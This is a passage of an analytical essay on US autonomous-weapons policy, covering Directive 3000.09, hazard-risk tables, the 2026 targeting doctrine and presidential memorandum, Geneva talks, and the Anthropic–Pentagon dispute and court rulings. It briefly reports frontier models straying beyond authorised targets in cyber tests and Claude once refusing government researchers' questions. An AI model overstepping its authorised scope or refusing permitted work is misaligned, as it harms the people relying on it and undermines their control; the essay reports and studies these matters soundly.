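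They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that evidence for the reviews accumulates during development. Companies could decide whether to use the advice. The tests themselves would take as long as before, but developers might find fewer serious faults at the end, when fixing them is most expensive.

### The belief that a person must approve each attack

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does. The same document explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons, and there would be none to review if a person had to approve each attack.

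The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every situation. CSIS examined the department's policy before the 2023 revision and found that it did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The revision did not add a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

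Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions over a stretch of desert for an hour, after scouts have reported only enemy tanks there. She understands how the munitions choose targets and what tends to confuse them. She could plausibly be exercising appropriate judgment even though nobody approves the individual strikes. That would be much harder to argue if she sent them over a city. The directive does not specify where between these cases judgment stops being appropriate.

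In June 2026, a Pentagon official added to the confusion by saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may accurately describe how American forces have used these weapons so far, but the practice can change without a change to the directive.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing was realistic, and that someone will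 watch for changes in the conditions of use. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
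- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but the exemption for defending bases is fairly generous. A new system like the Patriot would probably qualify in automatic mode, because an operator supervises it and it is meant to hit missiles and aircraft. Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Such a weapon needs an automatic mode because warning times are short, but that doesn't justify examining it less closely years before it enters service. Armed forces' long experience with these systems is a better reason for the exemption, although the Patriot's history makes that experience only partly reassuring.

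The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the review, but it set no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through it. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of these weapons, through 2029, and notice of any waiver. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not apply to the CIA,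 and that no government-wide policy covers law enforcement or border control.

### How the military ranks a hazard

The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, for the detailed engineering. It defines safety almost as strictly as the US glossary quoted earlier, but its method is much more permissive. Engineers list the ways a system could cause unintended harm, rate each hazard by severity and probability, and look up the resulting level of risk.

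| Probability during the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal hazard could make someone miss a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm than that.

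The standard describes the probabilities in words, but an appendix gives example figures. "Occasional" means between one in 1,000 and one in 100, "remote" means between one in a million and one in 1,000, and "improbable" means less than one in a million.

Suppose a loitering munition might mistake a civilian truck for a military one. This could kill the driver, so the hazard is catastrophic. The engineers estimate the chance at one in 2,000 per flight. Each munition flies only once, so this is also the probability over its life. That probability is in the remote band, and the table classifies a catastrophic hazard with remote probability as a serious risk.

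The engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they should reduce it by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then by adding warnings, and only then by relying on procedures and training. If they added a second sensor that reduced the chance of a mistaken attack to one in 5 million, the hazard would be rated improbable and the risk medium. The risk from a hazard that could kill someone can never be rated low, however rare the hazard is, unless the engineers eliminate it.

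Someone with enough authority must then accept whatever risk remains. A programme manager may accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to any serious or high risk. The army can therefore field the munition with its one-in-2,000 error rate if a programme executive officer and the users' representative agree, even though neither represents the truck drivers.

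Sorting hazards into bands hides large differences. If an army launches 10,000 of these munitions, an error rate of one in 2,000 means an average of five wrong attacks. A rate just under one in 1,000 means almost ten, and a rate of one in a million means 0.01. All three rates get the same probability rating. The severity ratings are just as coarse, because a hazard that could kill one truck driver and one that could bring down an airliner with 290 people on board are both rated catastrophic.

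The estimate of one in 2,000 also needs evidence from testing. By the 3/*n* rule, a programme needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to put a hazard below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and about 3 million to put it below one in a million. After only 300 tests without a failure, the error rate could still be nearly 1%, which would make the risk high.

Software failure rates are hard to estimate, so the standard requires engineers to rate software by how much control it has instead of how likely it is to fail. Software is classed as autonomous if it could cause an accident before anyone or anything could intervene. It is semi-autonomous if an operator or an independent safety mechanism would have time to act. There are three lower categories, the lowest of which is for software that has no effect on safety.

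The software's degree of control and the severity of the hazard together determine how much work the developers must do. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need the most thorough treatment, which is an analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code as well as in-depth safety testing. Adding a supervisor with a veto therefore does not reduce this work, which seems wise given how little the Patriots' supervisors were able to prevent. If a person must complete the software's command before anything happens, the developers may skip the code analysis. If they omit work required at the highest level, the standard treats the software as a high risk.

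These requirements suit ordinary programs better than learned ones. The code that runs a neural network can be short and correct even when the network classifies a truck as a tank. The error is somewhere in millions of learned numbers, so an engineer who reads every line of the code may find nothing wrong.

### AI that acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter that anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine is unclassified but not public, so only these reported passages are available.

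This change is limited, because the directive already allows weapons that act under human monitoring, and the department can approve fully autonomous ones. But officials had described having a human initiate each action as normal practice, and the doctrine now treats that as a stage the military may move past. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says that using AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not include any.

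On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside the conditions the system was designed for. That standard would be very demanding if enforced literally, because testers cannot try every condition the designers did not plan for.

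The memorandum also orders agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, and to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. They must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

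Whether faster deployment conflicts with rigorous testing depends on which barriers officials consider unnecessary. The Pentagon's policy on counter-drone weapons hints at what they might do. According to a department release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and should grant interim approvals when tests support "low or manageable risk". They must not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days.

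Delay can endanger soldiers under attack, and repeating an identical review protects nobody. But officials may not recognise a material change, because a retrained model can look like the same system on paper and still make different mistakes.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego raised similar concerns in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgment. He was worried about attacks on American and allied troops as well as on civilians. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American bases, so that its government would expel the troops. This is a more specific reason for testing how weapons withstand adversaries than the general fear of malfunction. He asked for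 answers by 26 June but had heard nothing when NOTUS interviewed him a week after the letter.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to give priority to reliable weapons, and that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he wanted Congress to write the central role of humans into law. A Senate defence bill would prohibit the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase is as vague in the bill as it is in the directive. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would be a more concrete improvement.

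### Whether the new directive exists

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. News coverage up to early December appears to contain neither a revised directive nor a report that one is late, so any changes to the directive are unknown. Tan called the update "pending" in late July. Wood and Hamilton, writing 20 days after the deadline, still described revision as a remedy under debate and used the existing review as their main example, which is only weak evidence that no new text existed.

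The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the secretary of defense to report any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, to the defense committees of Congress within 30 days, so some members may find out before the public does. The 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. Hegseth, who called for an "AI-first" military in January, announced the plans on 30 September. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

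### What states have agreed in Geneva

International law has no equivalent of the Pentagon's risk table, and no treaty sets a maximum error rate for weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States did not join, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has carried out legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Such a review examines whether an army could use a weapon lawfully, which is a separate question from how often the weapon makes mistakes.

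Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. In 2019 the participants endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, which include keeping humans responsible for decisions to use weapons and making risk assessment part of design and testing.

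In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a set of elements, including the characterization of autonomous weapons described earlier. The agreed text is weaker than the drafts, which had required targeting functions to be predictable and reliable. On this point it also requires less than American policy, since the Pentagon already expects its weapons to "function as anticipated" and assesses their reliability.

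It is less clear how far the elements go on testing and human control. The characterization does not require human control, because it uses the absence of human intervention only to identify which weapons it covers. The group had no power to make law, so the elements could serve only as material for a later agreement.

A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July shows how much can depend on such a definition. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI then selected a specific target, probably the propane tanks. If the operators chose the station as the target, American definitions might treat the software's choice of tanks as terminal guidance and the drone as semi-autonomous. If they only chose an area,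 the drone was autonomous. A reliability requirement might not have saved anyone, because the drone may have worked as its operators intended.

Most governments want to go further than the September text. At the United Nations, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and five voted against it. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a large majority there cannot override an objection in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban, partly on moral grounds, but the United States does not support one. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on military AI, which calls for rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, which is also not binding.

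The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and set up a two-year process without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments that want one sooner could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

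## The argument for putting safety research first

Neither American policy nor international law sets a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons, so armed forces largely decide for themselves when a weapon is ready. Many people think safety research should come first, but they can mean at least three different things by this, and someone who accepts one may reject the others.

### Three kinds of priority

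Putting safety research first can mean that an army does not use a weapon until research has made it reliable enough. Anthropic took this position in February 2026 on weapons run by frontier AI. Cummings takes a milder position and, citing the record of self-driving cars, calls for physical testing.

Putting safety research first could also mean studying weapons before other uses of AI, so a safety researcher who could work on chatbots, medical software or drones would choose drones. Hardly anyone defends this outright. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closest, because they want AI researchers to take part in regulating military AI at every stage. They argue that general policy cannot deal with risks that depend on how particular models behave, and they propose using that behaviour to define which weapons need new rules. But they do not claim that weapons deserve researchers more than everything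 else does. Weapons were not among the three problems prioritised in the Singapore research agenda.

Putting safety first can also mean funding it before new abilities in weapons budgets, so that the next million dollars pays for testing instead of longer range. The Defense Science Board leaned toward this view when it asked the Pentagon to fix its identification equipment after the Patriot losses. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, but it demands faster deployment too.

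A government could adopt either of these policies without the other. It could double its safety budget and still field a weapon the next day, or hold a weapon back for years without spending anything to make it safer.

### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Errors by autonomous weapons kill people, and nobody can undo them.
2. Present systems are not reliable enough.
3. Competition rewards speed more than testing.
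4. Research can reduce the errors.
5. Governments and companies do too little of this research.

If all five premises are true, there should be more safety research on autonomous weapons. The argument needs a further premise to show that armies should wait for the results, and another to show that safety research on weapons should come before safety research on other uses of AI.

The premise about deadly errors is true, but it is also true of older weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. An army that holds back a drone will usually attack with something else, so the drone's errors matter only in comparison with those of whatever replaces it. Defenders of the premise can reply that a fleet of drones may repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, which a gunship crew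 cannot do. That is a good reason for special care with large fleets, but a weaker one for special care with a single munition.

Whether present systems are reliable enough depends on the system and the task. A small model that recognises tanks in an empty desert may already be reliable enough. The public argument in 2026 was about using a language model, a much more general system, to choose targets.

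### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

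In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

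Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

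Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that the weapons would need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

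The statement gave no error rate and described no test. Anthropic knew its models better than any outsider, but it also had a reputation for caution to protect, so its word is useful evidence but well short of proof. Later events gave the claim some support. By the summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real computer systems during tests, and a model that strays beyond its authorised target in a cyber exercise is poorly suited to choosing targets in a war. Those models were attacking computers, though, and nobody has published a comparable trial of a frontier model in a weapon. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in autonomous weapons.

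The Pentagon's public answer was mostly about who should decide. Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The department also said it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions. If so, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would have had little effect on the department's plans at the time. But the department's own directive allows such weapons, and it wanted to remain free to build them.

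Michael's argument about exceptions was better. He later declared that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer facing a missile attack has no time to make that call. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but if the policy allows exceptions, someone has to grant them.

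On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a message about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. At a hearing in San Francisco that month, Judge Rita Lin said that the Pentagon could choose its own AI products and could have met its security concerns by just stopping its use of Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says government's Anthropic ban looks like punishment* (2026). She suspended the government's measures two days later. In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under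 the other law. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon abandoned its original claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, because a deployed model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

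The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved that problem, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation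 Upheld* (2026) points out.

| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must that person intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Is frontier AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons? | Not decided | Not decided |

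Neither court decided whether Amodei's claim about reliability was true. Lin recorded it only as Anthropic's belief, and according to Fortune (2026), she had said her March ruling was not about the policy debate. The appeals judges had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear of its supplier was reasonable, and it could be reasonable no matter how well Claude chose targets.

At an appeals court hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of a weapon, whoever supplies it.

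On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Without a rehearing, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of defence work, though other agencies may use it. Congress had not legislated on the reliability of military AI models when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the dispute.

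### Whether competition punishes caution

The dispute also supports the premise about competition. Hegseth had other suppliers, so he could dismiss concerns he called understandable. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to contracts that allowed use for all lawful purposes, according to Nolan, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he would push for the same two limits as Anthropic. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic and warning that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in.

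Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the general problem in a 2013 model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If two teams have abilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and the weaker team takes no precautions, the stronger team wins only if its *s* is below 0.3, which leaves more than a 70% chance of disaster. A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the weaker team's ability were 0.8, the stronger team would have to keep its *s* below 0.1 to win.

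Weapons fit this model imperfectly, because precautions can also help an army win. A drone that attacks its own side or chases decoys is a bad weapon, so commanders have a reason to test it. They have less reason to test for mistakes that kill foreign civilians but leave the mission intact. Suppliers also have less reason to test, because they can win a contract years before anyone uses the weapon in a war. Competition therefore probably distorts which errors get fixed more than it discourages testing overall.

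### What research could fix

There is good evidence that research reduces errors when systems are stable and failures are known, as in aviation, but much weaker evidence that it does so against an opponent who adapts. For weapons, this suggests concentrating on work that still helps when target recognition fails, such as limiting how many targets a drone can attack before someone checks the results, and paying people to attack the system. DARPA has done some of this. Its GARD programme produced public tools for testing defences against adversarial inputs, and in 2025 its SABER programme began building a team to attack battlefield AI.

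Outside researchers have trouble contributing because they rarely see the failures. According to the District Court, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before military use, without supervision by Anthropic. This is a sensible way to keep a supplier from grading its own work, but it also means that Anthropic's engineers, who are best able to fix a fault, learn only what the Pentagon tells them, and outside researchers learn even less.

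Joint research of the kind Amodei offered would have narrowed this gap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want wider participation, but they also warn that military AI threatens the openness of AI research. A scientist who learns how a weapon fails may have to keep it secret, and so be unable to warn the designers of a civilian system with the same fault. Some scientists will also refuse to take part because they don't want to make such weapons seem respectable.

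### How much money and how many people

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first with a separate section for autonomy. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The request did not show how much of this would pay for safety research.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently oversees operational testing from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. The office covers every kind of weapon, but even if all 46 people worked only on autonomy, each would have to oversee about $290 million of annual spending.

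These figures leave out the much larger test organisations of the army, navy and air force, and the testing that companies do as they develop weapons. Hegseth argued that the central office duplicated this work. But the office was valuable because it reported to people who were not responsible for getting the weapon into service. If testers inside a programme find a serious fault, the delay counts against their own managers.

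Research is similarly unbalanced, though the measures are crude. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Margarita Konaev and colleagues at CSET searched descriptions of American military research in 2021 and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 projects on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. An engineer can make a drone more reliable without using the word "trust" or calling the work safety research, so the real shares are probably higher.

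None of this shows what the right share is. If 2% were enough to find and fix the important faults, there would be no reason to spend more. The better evidence of neglect is that the military left known problems unfixed, as it did before the Patriot losses. More research would have helped those airmen only if someone had acted on it.

### The case for moving fast

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and it sets up a body that can waive requirements not fixed by law. It also requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

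There is a serious case for fielding autonomous weapons without waiting for more safety research, because soldiers can die for lack of a weapon as well as from a faulty one. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack alone may destroy a gun that would otherwise have kept firing on a town. If the army holds that drone back for another year of trials, the gun may kill more people in the town. These victims are harder to count than those of a faulty drone because no investigator reports on deaths that a weapon still in the laboratory might have prevented.

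Engineers may also learn less from waiting than they hope. Cummings found that designers had not foreseen the causes of most self-driving car crashes, and an army that tests its weapons only in the laboratory will miss the same kinds of fault. An enemy that fields its weapons early will discover their faults sooner and may correct them before the more careful side has begun correcting its own. Capable weapons may even save lives without being fired, by deterring an attack and so preventing a war.

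A government also has a fair claim to make these decisions itself, since voters can remove it but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable for anyone planning an operation. It supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but does not show that the other supplier's model would be more reliable.

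The strategy's general claim is harder to defend because it compares two risks without measuring either. The result will differ between a gun that protects a ship from missiles and a swarm of drones that hunts people in a city.

### When delay costs more lives than error

Suppose a weapon would save *s* lives a month compared with whatever the army would use instead, but in its present state would wrongly kill *e*₀ people a month. *T* months of research would reduce wrongful deaths to *e*₁ a month. In a war lasting *L* months, the army has three options.

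- If it fields the weapon now and never fixes it, the net number of lives saved is (*s* − *e*₀)*L*.
- If it waits for the research, the number is (*s* − *e*₁)(*L* − *T*).
- If it fields the weapon now and fixes it after *T* months, the number is (*s* − *e*₀)*T* + (*s* − *e*₁)(*L* − *T*).

Suppose the war lasts 60 months, the weapon saves 20 lives a month, and 12 months of research would cut wrongful deaths to one a month. The table compares a fairly good weapon with a bad one.

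| Policy | Wrongly kills 5 a month at first | Wrongly kills 25 a month at first |
|---|---|---|
| Field now, never fix | 900 saved | 300 lost |
| Wait for the research | 912 saved | 912 saved |
| Field now, fix after 12 months | 1,092 saved | 852 saved |

Waiting is clearly best for the bad weapon, but the army should field the better one at once and keep working on it. Waiting to field the better weapon is only slightly better than never fixing it, and would save only 798 lives if the research took 18 months instead of 12.

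More generally, if the research would go equally well either way, waiting saves lives only when *e*₀ is greater than *s*, meaning that the weapon currently does more harm than good. The case for delaying a weapon that already does more good than harm therefore relies on a prediction that the army will not fix it once it is in service, or that fielding it will slow the research. The Patriot's history makes that prediction plausible. But fielding could also speed up the research by producing data, if someone records the mistakes.

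A country at peace has less to lose by waiting. If there is a 5% chance that a war will begin at a random time during the 12 months of research, the expected loss from delaying the better weapon is 0.05 × 6 × 15, or 4.5 lives, because the army would on average go without it for six months of such a war. For an army already at war, the expected loss is 12 × 15, or 180 lives.

The risk of a rare disaster can reverse all these results. If there is a 1% chance that a shared fault will set off an escalation that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which is more than the 900 the better weapon would save without a fix. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 100 lives, and fielding the weapon looks right again. An army can't find out by testing which figure is closer, because nobody can run hundreds of trial crises with the enemy's real weapons. I think much of the disagreement between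 the Pentagon and its critics is about the chance of such a disaster, even when they argue about ordinary reliability.

The calculation also gives every life equal weight. The people a weapon saves are often soldiers in the army that uses it, while the people it wrongly kills are often foreign civilians. A general who gives those civilians' lives less weight will field the weapon sooner than equal weighting would justify.

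### Research that brings weapons into use sooner

Safety research may bring autonomous weapons into use sooner. The Pentagon's directive requires evidence that a weapon works as anticipated before it is approved, so making a target recogniser more reliable removes an obstacle to using it. The work Amodei offered would have had this effect if it had succeeded, and he seems to have accepted that, since he thought such weapons might be needed.

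More use of autonomous weapons can cancel the gain from a lower error rate, just as more flights can cancel the gain from a lower crash rate. If the additional attacks replace shelling, civilians may be safer, but if nobody would otherwise have made them, civilians are in more danger. In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and three colleagues warned that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home.

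Some kinds of safety research are less likely to make autonomous weapons more attractive. Better tests can show that a weapon should not be deployed, and limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make reduces the damage from undiscovered faults. People who oppose autonomous weapons altogether could support this work, although an army may still treat a passed test as permission to buy more.

### Pandemics and general AI

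Even if autonomous weapons need more safety research, the next researcher may be more useful working on another problem, if they can prevent more harm there. That depends on the size of each problem, how many people already work on it and how easy it is to make progress on.

If errors by autonomous weapons killed 500 people a year and one more researcher could reduce this by 0.1%, that researcher would save one life every two years. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If AI created a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly, the expected toll would be 150,000 deaths a year, and a researcher who reduced that toll by one part in 300,000 would do as much good as the one working on weapons. The same argument applies to research on general AI, where the toll could be much larger and the probability is even harder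 to estimate.

All of these numbers except the COVID-19 estimate are invented, and the comparison is quite sensitive to them. If autonomous weapons caused an escalation between nuclear powers, the harm would be comparable to that of a pandemic. Weapons safety research may also produce results sooner, because engineers can see whether a drone attacked the wrong vehicle, while someone who helps prevent a pandemic may never know it. Researchers also can't easily switch fields. A radar expert at a defence company is unlikely to become a virologist, so her practical choice is between making a weapon safer and making it more powerful.

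Some safety research is also useful in several fields. A method that detects when a model is in unfamiliar surroundings could help a drone, a car and a hospital scanner, and research on keeping AI agents within their authorised limits matters for both weapons and office software. This weakens the case for moving general safety researchers into weapons work, because armies will benefit from much of their research anyway. The case for spending more of the weapons budget on safety remains strong, because that money would otherwise mostly buy more weapons, and few people outside the armed forces can test how a particular drone fails.

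## Whether a reliable autonomous weapon would be acceptable

Suppose safety research succeeds, and an army builds a drone that attacks the wrong person in 0.2% of its engagements, even when the enemy tries to fool it. Trained soldiers on the same battlefield do so in 2% of theirs. The drone is still not entirely safe, but Anthropic's objection that frontier models are too unreliable for such weapons would no longer apply, and an army that sent soldiers instead would be accepting ten times as many mistaken attacks.

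The ICRC and Human Rights Watch would still want this drone prohibited. Some objections to it don't depend on its error rate, and a few get stronger as the weapon improves.

### Soldiers who are afraid or angry

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for a reliable autonomous weapon. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he predicted that robots would never behave perfectly in war but could behave better than soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether a man in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Its designers can also leave out fear, anger and the desire for revenge. Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the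 USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported needlessly hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging Iraqi property, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

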